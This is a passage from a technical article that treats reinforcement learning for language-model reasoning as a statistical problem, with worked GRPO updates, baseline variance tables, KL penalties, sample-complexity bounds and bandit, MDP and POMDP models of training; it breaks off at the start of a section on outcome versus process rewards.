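# Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model Reasoning as a Statistical Problem

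## What reward-based training estimates and what counts as a sample

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts toward the actions that scored well. In outline, a large language model learns to reason this way by writing several attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task. A checker marks each attempt, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Zuo et al., 2025) treats OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the milestones of this approach.

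Reward-based training relies on estimates because a model's true success rate on a problem can't be observed directly. The training program counts only how many of a handful of attempts pass, and must use such counts to work out how to change the model's billions of parameters. Statistics can address how reliable these estimates are and how many attempts are needed to make them good.

A *prompt* is the text the model receives, and a *response* is one complete text the model produces for it, including the reasoning and the final answer. The model generates a response one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ therefore has a definite probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The model is called a *policy* when viewed as a rule that assigns these probabilities,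 and $\theta$ denotes its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The *base model* is the policy before reward-based training. A *verifier*, which may be a program or another model, grades each response with a *reward* $r(x,y)$. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Training tries to raise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

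$J$ is the average reward when a prompt is drawn from the collection $D$ and a response is drawn from the policy. With 0/1 rewards, it is the probability that the verifier accepts a response to a random training prompt. In practice, $D$ is a finite list of problems, and Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that guarantees then hold conditionally on that list. Claims about problems outside the list need a further argument. The formula treats a whole response as a single choice, whereas a Markov decision process (MDP) splits it into a sequence of choices, and a partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds hidden information.

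### The gradient and its estimate

To raise $J$, the training program needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every text the model could write. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, estimates it from samples instead. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, base the derivation on a single identity from calculus, $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$. For one prompt,

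$$\nabla J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling a response, grading it, and multiplying the reward by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This gradient, called the *score*, points in the direction that makes the response more likely. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over repeated draws equals the true gradient. This requires the responses to come from the current policy and the reward rule not to depend on $\theta$. If the verifier is faulty, the estimate is still unbiased, but for the gradient of the faulty reward.

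With 0/1 rewards, the update looks like ordinary supervised training on the model's own accepted outputs. A model that never produces an accepted output therefore learns nothing, and Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the algorithm changes this.

Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a number $b(x)$, from each reward. This doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and the score therefore averages to zero: $\sum_y\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta=\nabla 1=0$. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) write in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that minimizes the estimate's variance is the prompt's expected reward. Because the expected reward is unknown, proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network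 to predict it, typically one about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need the second network. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question.

### One update by hand

Take a prompt with eight responses, two of them correct. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25, so each correct response sits 0.75 above the mean and each incorrect one 0.25 below. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group. With the $1/G$ formula that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) writes out, this is $\sqrt{(2\cdot0.75^2+6\cdot0.25^2)/8}\approx0.433$. The resulting *advantages* are about $+1.73$ and $-0.58$. Writing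 $s_i$ for the score of response $i$ and $\eta$ for the step size, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\eta}{8}\big[\,1.73\,(s_1+s_2)-0.58\,(s_3+\dots+s_8)\,\big].$$

Every token in a response has the same advantage, so training reinforces a bad step in a correct response as strongly as the good steps. If all eight responses had failed, or all eight had succeeded, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing.

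How good is such an estimate? Three quantities describe it. *Bias* is the gap between the estimate's average and the truth, *variance* is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average, and *mean squared error*, the average squared distance from the truth, equals bias squared plus variance. A toy policy makes them computable. Let it have one parameter $\theta$ and a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of answering correctly, with $p=0.25$ at the moment. The true gradient is $p(1-p)=0.1875$. For groups of eight, without the division by the standard deviation, exact calculation gives:

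| Baseline | Average estimate | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1875 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |
| Mean of the other seven rewards | 0.1875 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| Mean of all eight rewards | 0.1641 | 0.0054 | 0.0060 |
| True success probability | 0.1875 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |

A group baseline roughly halves the error. The mean of all eight is biased, since each response's own reward leaks into its baseline, and the average estimate shrinks to $(G-1)/G$ of the truth, here seven eighths. Its mean squared error is nevertheless lower than that of the unbiased version in the row above. The bias does no harm either: it rescales the whole gradient, and Zhou and colleagues note that a larger step size undoes it. (How the error depends on group size is a subject of its own.)

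Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the training objective. Davis and Recht show that, for large groups, the update follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, averaged over prompts, rather than that of $p$, the probability that the policy solves a prompt. The function's slope is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves once in a hundred tries, so the rarely solved prompt gets about five times the weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and removes the division. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to plain $p$, but they regard these as closely related objectives, like two loss functions in classification. Both descriptions are correct, because whether the estimate is biased depends on the target: it is biased for the gradient of $p$ but nearly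 unbiased for the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

GRPO as first published also divides by the length of each response. This reinforces each token more strongly in short correct responses and penalizes each token less in long incorrect ones, so incorrect responses tend to get longer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropping both divisions made incorrect responses substantially shorter on the test benchmarks. The original algorithm also allows several updates from one batch of responses. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio of new to old probabilities, which it clips to a narrow range.

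### The penalty for leaving the base model

Many training recipes subtract a price for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model from which training started:

$$J_\beta(\theta)=J(\theta)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The inner average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy puts probability where the reference has little. In the toy policy, going from $p=0.25$ to $p=0.5$ produces a divergence of 0.14. At $\beta=0.04$, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.006, while the reward rises by 0.25. The divergence can be far larger for long responses, since every token contributes to it.

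The habit of penalizing divergence from a reference model comes from training on human preferences, where the reward is itself a learned model and is accurate only near the text it learned from. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that a rule-based verifier removes this concern, so the penalty can be dropped, which also saves the memory used by the reference model. Reported results partly support this. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. In the ablations in *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), the penalty was not critical, though the final recipe kept it for stability. The penalty also has other purposes. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) list limiting language drift and the forgetting of earlier skills, and they found that the penalty steadied training on responses from out-of-date policies.

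Shah and colleagues mainly study an easily missed error in estimating the gradient of the divergence penalty. The divergence must be estimated from sampled responses, and an unbiased estimate of it can have a biased gradient, because differentiating the estimate ignores that $\theta$ also determines which responses are sampled. For example, if the sampled log-ratio is added to the loss, its derivative is the score, which averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without moving the model toward the reference. Subtracting the same log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient. GRPO puts a different estimate into the loss, but its gradient is also biased. When Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, putting the log-ratio in the loss made several runs unstable, while GRPO's version stayed stable despite its bias. Subtracting the log-ratio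 from the reward produced the better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

### How many samples, and samples of what

*Sample complexity* is the smallest number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a stated threshold $\varepsilon$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) is organized around this concept. For policies, the error is usually the gap in expected reward between the learned policy and the best one available. Analysing a particular algorithm gives an upper bound on sample complexity. A lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm, and the standard proof constructs problems so similar that no algorithm can use the data to distinguish them.

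Suppose a verifier accepts either 50% or 51% of a policy's responses. Inequalities collected by Chen and colleagues imply that any rule for deciding between the two rates from 1,250 graded responses errs at least a quarter of the time in one of the two cases. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples this number of responses. The required sample size therefore scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the difference, or equivalently the error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ responses. The *minimax rate* is the error, as a function of sample size, that the best possible method guarantees on the hardest problem of a class. Easier problems in the class may need far less data.

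This leaves open what $n$ counts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one mathematics problem, and its accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included this one gave the same accuracy. This appears to contradict theorems that require thousands of samples. The table gives counts for one of the one-problem runs up to step 1,400, around when the model began to overfit the problem.

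| Unit | Meaning | Count in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A distinct training problem | 1 |
| Response | One text sampled from the policy | 1,024 per step, about 1.4 million in all |
| Reward query | One grading of one response | About 1.4 million |
| Token | One word or fragment generated | At most about 4.4 billion |
| Offline trajectory | A stored response from an earlier or different policy | 0 |

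Training on the larger set used the same pipeline and batch size, so the experiment gives evidence about how many distinct problems training needs. It does not test a theorem about the number of responses or reward queries. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) also uses "sample" to mean a problem when it reports that training on one well-designed problem can outperform training on larger datasets.

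Theorists also count samples differently. Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee that needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode. Counted in steps, the same guarantee needs $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$. Results that use the same unit can still differ in what $\varepsilon$ measures. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that about $1/\varepsilon$ samples suffice for small $\varepsilon$, where earlier analyses had $1/\varepsilon^2$, but its $\varepsilon$ measures distance from the best value of the penalized objective. The relative value of different kinds of samples can also change during training. In an experiment in *DeepSeekMath*, training on accepted responses from the initial model kept pace early on with training on fresh ones, then fell clearly behind.

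Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested which count predicts learning. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player must switch to another. They controlled how rarely the training games showed the switch, then applied GRPO. When the switch was rare, a run usually learned it for all nine test rules or for none. The outcome was predicted by the expected number of groups containing at least one successful switch, which they computed from the base model before GRPO training. At about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning the switch. The total number of attempts was a poor predictor. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did when they were in groups of 256. The number of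 distinct problems was no better, since showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that learned the switch from 1 of 10 to all 10.

This is because, as the worked update shows, a group without a success has zero advantages, and a second success in a group adds little to the first. If a policy succeeds once in a hundred tries, 6,400 responses contain 64 successes on average however they are grouped, but groups of 8 yield about 62 groups with a success and groups of 256 only about 23. The figure of 35 is specific to these tiny models, and it changed with the learning rate, the optimizer and the model size. The unit to count, a group with at least one success, stayed the same across 910 further runs with altered training recipes.

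A theorem holds for every problem that meets its assumptions, but it does not show whether a given language model meets them. A controlled experiment can show what causes a difference in its own setting. An observed training run shows that a result is attainable at full scale, but usually does not isolate the cause.

### Where the errors enter

Error has four sources. The first is the sampling of prompts. The training list is a sample of the problems people care about, and each update uses only a batch from that list. Sampling more responses per prompt does not reduce this error. The second is the sampling of responses, which produces the noise in the toy table above.

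The reward may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues repeated their one-problem training with many different problems. One of these, not the one that produced the 73.6% result, asks for a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048, about 12.699, but the answer is labeled 12.8. Of 128 responses from the base model, 57.8% gave 12.7 or 12.70 and 6.3% gave 12.8, so a verifier that uses the label rejects the more accurate answer and rewards 12.8. Training on this problem still worked, which is a reason to measure the effect of wrong rewards rather than assume it.

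Finally, sampling noise affects the measured gain. Three of the six mathematics tests in the same experiments have only 30 or 40 questions, and Wang and colleagues ran each of these three eight times and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling responses but not the noise from having so few questions, which on a 30-question test can leave a standard error of up to nine percentage points in a model's score. Comparing the base and trained models on the same questions cancels part of this remaining noise, though how much depends on whether the same questions are hard for both.

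## Theory of the setting as one choice, many choices or hidden information

Theorists can treat the same training run as a single choice, an MDP or a POMDP. The description determines which theorems apply and how many samples they require, but it does not change what the computer does.

### Three models of one training run

In a *contextual bandit*, a learner sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. The episode then ends, so the learner has no later actions to plan. Here the context is the prompt and the action is the entire response. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) points out that the amount of data contextual bandit algorithms need does not depend on the number of contexts and grows at most logarithmically with the number of candidate policies. The difficulty is instead the size of the action set, which contains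 every text the model could write.

A *token-level MDP* breaks the response up. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token with no randomness. The reward is zero until the response ends and the verifier grades it. Every unfinished text $s$ now has a value, the expected reward if the policy continues from there:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,V^\pi(s+a),$$

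where $s+a$ is the text with token $a$ appended, and the value of a finished response is its reward. A token that leads to a higher value has raised the chance of success, so this model suits proofs about individual steps.

A POMDP adds a state that the policy cannot observe. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual form. At turn $t$ the environment is in a hidden state $s_t$, and the agent receives an observation $o_t$ whose distribution depends on $s_t$. The agent then draws an action from $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$, where $h_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_t)$ is the history. The environment moves to a new state, and the reward depends on both the hidden state and the action.

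| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and all tokens so far | Facts about the task or environment, partly hidden |
| Action | The whole response | The next token | A message, a tool call or a final answer |
| Observation | The prompt | The full state | A tool's output or a user's reply |
| Transition | None | Appends the token | Unknown and possibly random |
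| Reward | One grade | One grade after the last token | Depends on the hidden state, often arrives only at the end |
| Suited to proving | How many graded responses a class of policies needs | What a single step contributes | What evidence is worth, and what its absence costs |

With an outcome reward, the bandit and the token-level MDP lead to the same update. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the score of the response is the sum of the token scores. The two models differ only when an algorithm estimates values for unfinished responses.

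### From a small table to a vocabulary

Statisticians understand the sample complexity of MDPs best in the tabular case, where the learner keeps a separate entry for each state-action pair and nothing learned about one entry carries over to another. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, show that natural policy gradient, a method related to PPO, matches the earlier count of $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ steps up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. They assume known rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, unknown transition probabilities that vary from step to step, and a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action.

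Now take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 1,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Then $A=10^5$ and $H=10^3$. The states are all the texts that can precede a token, about $10^{4995}$ of them. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the formula gives

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\approx 10^{4995}\cdot10^{5}\cdot10^{12}\cdot10^{2}=10^{5014}.$$

The one-problem training run described earlier generated fewer than $10^{10}$ tokens, but even a hypothetical MDP with two states and the same vocabulary and length would need about $2\times10^{19}$ samples. Other versions of the theory don't avoid this problem, because their rates also contain the product $SA$. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the rate $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ for endless tasks with a discount factor $\gamma$. For a learner that can only play full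 episodes, it gives a total shortfall in reward of at least order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ over $K$ episodes.

Strictly, the formula is for a different problem, because the transitions of the token process are known. Each step just appends a token. The learner doesn't know which responses the verifier accepts, and without further structure this makes learning just as hard. Suppose the verifier accepts exactly one of the $10^{5000}$ possible responses and a rejection carries no information about the rest. Any learner must then grade about half of them, on average, before it finds the right one.

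Useful guarantees therefore require that evidence about one text also apply to others. Theorists usually achieve this by assuming that the best policy or value function belongs to a restricted set, called a *function class*. Krishnamurthy and colleagues obtain a bound of order $MK^2H^6\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^3$ episodes for $K$ actions, $|\Pi|$ candidate policies and at most $M$ hidden states per step. The bound does not depend on how many distinct observations those states produce, but it requires deterministic transitions, an optimal value that depends only on the current observation and action, and a class that contains this value function. The token process meets the first two conditions automatically. However, if every unfinished text is a separate state, $M$ is astronomically large, so the bound helps only where a few hidden states generate the many texts.

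The logarithm is also large. A network with 1.5 billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{24\text{ billion}}$ policies, a number whose natural logarithm is about 17 billion, roughly ten thousand times the number of responses in the one-problem run. Later results therefore also use response coverage, which measures how much probability the base model already gives to optimal responses. Theorists settled the tabular limits only recently, and not for every kind of MDP. Chen and colleagues describe these limits as a first step toward the theory of function classes.

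### What the policy cannot see

A process is *Markov* if its current state contains all the past information relevant to its future. The token process is Markov by construction because its state is the whole text so far, and a model that reads all of that text observes the full state. Any interaction between an agent and its tools is also an MDP if the state is defined as the full record of messages, calls and results. *From Novice to Expert* (2024) introduces the agent's task as a POMDP, then defines the state as the complete history of prompts, observations and actions, as in the MDP description.

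Treating the full record as the state is legitimate, but it removes no uncertainty. After a tool call, the next text comes from outside the policy, with probabilities the learner does not know, and long histories almost never repeat. A hidden-state model is useful because it can identify what different histories have in common. The construction also fails if the policy doesn't read the full record. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, note that agent software truncates or summarizes long histories. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) defines a policy whose input is only the goal and the current observation.

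Hidden information enters language-model tasks in several ways. A user may ask for a flight without mentioning a budget. A coding agent has to guess what is in the files it has not opened. On a mathematics problem, the verifier has the correct answer during training, but no one supplies the answer when the trained model is given a new problem. The mathematics case differs from the other two because the problem statement already determines the answer. The model is uncertain only because its computation is limited, whereas standard probability theory assumes a reasoner that sees every consequence of what it knows.

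A *belief state* is the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. If the hidden state $s$ stays fixed, Bayes' rule updates the belief $b_t$ after action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$:

$$b_{t+1}(s)=\frac{O(o_t\mid s,a_t)\,b_t(s)}{\sum_{s'}O(o_t\mid s',a_t)\,b_t(s')},$$

where $O$ is the probability of the observation under each hypothesis. Suppose a coding agent knows that a bug sits in either the parser or the database code and considers both equally likely. An unreliable test fails 80% of the time if the parser is at fault and 20% of the time if the database code is. After one failure, the belief in the parser rises from 0.5 to $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=0.8$. A second failure raises it to 0.94, whereas a pass brings it back to 0.5.

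Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for repairing the right part and loses 0.05 per test. Testing once and following the result yields $0.80-0.05=0.75$ on average. Always testing three times and following the majority yields $0.896-0.15=0.746$. A third plan is the only one that uses test results to decide whether to keep testing. It tests twice and runs a third test only if the first two disagree. It makes the same repairs as the three-test plan but uses 2.32 tests on average, so it yields 0.780, the most of the three plans.

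If the hidden state can change between observations, the agent must predict the change before applying Bayes' rule. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that an earlier version of their algorithm omitted the prediction and so computed wrong beliefs. With a correct update, an optimal policy can depend on the belief alone, and the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. Solving this MDP exactly is intractable in general, even when every probability is known.

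A language model that reads the full history has enough information to compute the belief, but it won't necessarily do so. In the example above, "fail, then pass" and "pass, then fail" lead to the same belief, but a model may respond to them differently because the texts differ. Chattopadhayay and Halder therefore use a separate program to compute the belief and show the model only the result. This improved rewards and calibration on two test problems, but the program needs the correct probabilities in advance.

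### Training a policy to act on evidence

Ordinary reward-based training might not teach a model to gather evidence at all. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that in a known MDP, some deterministic policy that goes straight to the answer is optimal, and trying a wrong path before backtracking only uses extra tokens. Each training problem has a fixed answer, so a policy can maximize the training objective by memorizing the answers. By this argument, the objective doesn't reward reflection, and it can't be used to explain why reflection should help on new problems.

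Their alternative, *Bayes-adaptive* reinforcement learning, treats the MDP itself as hidden. Each hypothesis $\mathcal M$ assumes a different correct answer and therefore a different reward function $r_{\mathcal M}$, and the policy maximizes the reward averaged over its current belief:

$$J_{\text{Bayes}}=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \mathbb E_{\mathcal M\sim p(\mathcal M\mid h_t)}\,r_{\mathcal M}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

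A step can now be worth taking because it rules out a hypothesis. In the paper's illustration, the reward is equally likely to be at any of the four leaves of a binary tree. A policy that looks only at its current node always takes the same route and succeeds with probability 1/4, or $1/2^{d-1}$ in a tree of depth $d$. An adaptive policy that finds no reward at a leaf backtracks and tries another until it succeeds.

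This exponential gap depends heavily on what the state contains. A policy whose state includes its own path could visit all four leaves in a fixed order and collect the reward without using feedback. Feedback becomes essential when the policy must stop and commit to one answer. A language model's state includes its path, since the model reads its own text. But the model gets no feedback on a new problem, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model must infer it from the text.

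The BARL algorithm samples several candidate answers to each training prompt and treats each as a hypothesis. It weights each candidate by the probability the model gives it, and lowers that weight when the observed rewards differ from those the candidate predicts. In a synthetic task, the model had to repeat a token from the prompt exactly three times, with different tokens in training and testing. A model with standard training memorized the training solutions and failed on the new tokens, while one trained with BARL learned to switch strategies. On mathematics benchmarks, with three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, BARL was more accurate than GRPO and used up to 50% fewer tokens. It also used up to 39% fewer tokens than a baseline that rewarded progress toward the correct answer. A model's accuracy did not correlate strongly with how often it reflected, so the gain seems to come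 from better-chosen attempts rather than more reflection.

An agent that can question an outside source receives evidence during the task. In *ECHO*, Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) use a short construction to prove a separation between agents that use this evidence and agents that ignore it. The hidden state is a string of $d$ random bits. A fixed first action reveals the first bit. After that, the environment reveals the next bit only if the agent's action equals the bit it has just seen, and an agent that makes one mistake can no longer succeed. An agent that copies the last observation always succeeds. An agent that ignores its observations must guess $d-1$ fair coin flips, so it succeeds with probability at most $2^{1-d}$, about 0.2% for $d=10$.

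The proof is sound, but the losing policies are extreme because they receive only the turn number as input. A language model trained with GRPO reads its observations, so the theorem does not apply to it. In a result more directly about training, Nath and colleagues show that the quality of each question generally cannot be determined from an episode's total reward, because episodes with equal totals can contain questions of different quality. This ambiguity adds noise to the gradient, but weighting the scores of all actions by the total reward, as REINFORCE does, still gives an unbiased estimate.

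They used a guessing game to test how much the noise matters. The agent must find a secret number by asking another language model about the number's properties, such as parity or divisibility. ECHO, their training method, scores each question mainly by the fraction of remaining candidates it eliminates, then compares that score with the scores of questions at the same turn in parallel games. The GRPO baseline used the same rewards but assigned every turn the game's total reward.

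| Policy in the guessing game | Games solved | Questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained on the game | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| The same model with GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| The same model with ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |
| Reference program that knows the secret | 86.2% | 29.6% |

The comparison with GRPO is more informative because the methods differ only in how they assign credit, and the 31-point gap is about 14 times its standard error. The lead over Claude, at about 1.1 standard errors, is too small to establish a difference. In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model had to build a structure from partial descriptions, and with ECHO it completed more structures than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Sonnet 5. Both tasks last only 10 to 20 turns. The guessing game also provides an exact belief, which would not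 be available in web search or medical diagnosis.

When the model does not maintain an exact belief about the hidden state, its own errors can accumulate. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, measure the belief's deviation from the truth as $\Psi(b)=-\log b(s^\star)$, where $s^\star$ is the true hidden state. This is zero when the model is certain of the true state and grows as the model assigns that state less probability. They assume that the model's updating errors grow at least in proportion to $\Psi$ once $\Psi$ is large. Under some further conditions, the expected deviation then no longer falls once $\Psi$ passes a threshold, and they call the region beyond that threshold a *belief trap*.

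An agent in a trap asks useless or repetitive questions, which can reduce the credit that earlier good questions receive. The analysis concerns training with a learned value estimate, as in PPO. Suppose a good question comes $\Delta$ turns before the trap and $L$ unproductive turns follow. The expected advantage of the good question turns negative if $\kappa\rho>\Delta/L$, where $\rho$ is the average loss of belief in the truth per trapped turn and $\kappa$ is the minimum sensitivity of the value estimate to that belief. For $\Delta=2$ and $L=20$, training discourages the good question if $\kappa\rho$ is above 0.1.

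The remedy is to cut off a training episode once the set of remaining hypotheses has stopped shrinking for several turns. Across five puzzle-like tasks, this raised scores by up to 30 points and cut tokens by up to 34%. Zou and colleagues also checked parts of the theory. On one task, the updating errors of a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model grew with the deviation, as assumed, and on two tasks early tokens in failed episodes did receive negative advantages. The method's weak point is detecting the trap, because a language model's belief can't be read directly and the method must rely on signals such as repeated questions, mostly designed for each task.

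### The cost of uninformative observations

These methods assume that useful evidence exists. Without it, learning a POMDP can take exponentially many samples. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) explain this with a combination lock in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* The environment starts in a good state. At each step, one unknown action keeps it there, and every other action moves it permanently to a bad state. The two states produce identical observations until the last step, where only the good state earns a reward. If the learner makes six choices among ten actions, it has to search a million sequences. If it could see the state, it would find the correct actions one at a time in at most 60 episodes.

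Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the general lower bound, which is of order $K^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for $K$ actions and holds even when the transitions are deterministic. The same difficulty can arise without hidden states. In the token-level MDP, the learner sees the full state but cannot tell from the text whether it can still lead to a correct answer, so it can face the same search when a verifier grades only the end. Process rewards are one attempt to supply the missing signal.

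For POMDPs, the remedy is a condition on the matrix that has one column per hidden state, listing the probability of each observation in that state. The matrix's smallest singular value, $\alpha$, measures how well observations distinguish the hidden states, or any mixtures of them. In the bug example, the columns are $(0.8,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.8)$, and $\alpha=0.6$. With failure rates of 51% and 49%, $\alpha$ would be 0.02, and with equal rates it would be zero.

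*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proved that a polynomial number of samples suffices if $\alpha$ is bounded away from zero at every step and there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states. The number grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. If either condition fails, some problems need on the order of $A^{H-1}$ samples. Liu and colleagues relaxed the requirement by allowing observations over $m$ consecutive steps to jointly distinguish the states. This suits tool use, where a well-chosen test is informative even though a single message may not be. The number of samples grows exponentially with $m$, and they proved that this growth and some dependence on $1/\alpha$ are unavoidable.

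The *latent MDP* is a special case that is close to the Bayes-adaptive model of reasoning. The environment is one of several MDPs, drawn at the start of each episode and hidden from the learner. Liu and colleagues recall that learning in this setting is still exponentially hard in the worst case, but becomes tractable, under additional assumptions, if the learner finds out afterwards which MDP it faced. Training on problems with known answers provides this kind of hindsight.

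None of these bounds yields a usable number for a language-model agent, because they are polynomial in the numbers of hidden states, actions and observations, and all three are enormous when the agent reads and writes free text. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) constructs problems in which the dependence on the number of observations is unavoidable. The algorithms are also impractical. A direct implementation of the one that Liu and colleagues analyse takes exponential time in the worst case. The useful lesson is the qualitative one that more episodes are a poor substitute for observations that distinguish the hypotheses.

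### Is agent training a different problem?

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of over five hundred works, describes conventional training on single answers as a "degenerate" MDP with one step, and agent training as a POMDP. The contrast is apt because an agent's environment responds to its actions, and a good policy may have to ask for missing information before answering.

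As a mathematical claim, though, the survey's distinction between single-answer training and agent training is too sharp. Single-answer training has one step only if the whole response counts as one action. If each token counts as an action, the same run is an MDP with thousands of steps. Hidden information does not separate the two cases either, since a single-answer model does not know the correct answer to a new problem, and an agent in a simulator that displays everything faces no hidden state. The survey also associates agents with rewards for intermediate progress, but this does not separate the cases, because *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* studies agents with a single reward at the end.

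The settings are better distinguished by the source of the text between the policy's actions. In single-answer training, the policy writes every token after the prompt, so the training program can return to any unfinished response and sample a hundred continuations to estimate its value. Simulator-based theorems assume this kind of access. A live website or a user may not allow a second try from the same point, so an agent trained on them must learn from the episodes it gets.

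## Theory comparing final-answer rewards with step-by-step rewards

An outcome reward gives a single score to a response of $H$ steps, where a step can be a token, a line of a proof or a tool call. A process reward scores each step, which usually takes more work because a person or program has to judge every one. A learner that sees only the single score may need extra responses. Under favourable assumptions, the number of extra responses is a modest power of $H$, but it is exponential in $H$ for some tasks in which one wrong step spoils the whole response.

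### Covering steps and covering whole responses

Much of this theory concerns *offline* data, a fixed set of $n$ responses from a data-collecting policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. The learner uses them to find a better policy $\pi$, so the data must contain enough of what $\pi$ would do. *Trajectory concentrability* compares the two policies on whole responses $\tau$, and *state-action concentrability* compares them on single steps:

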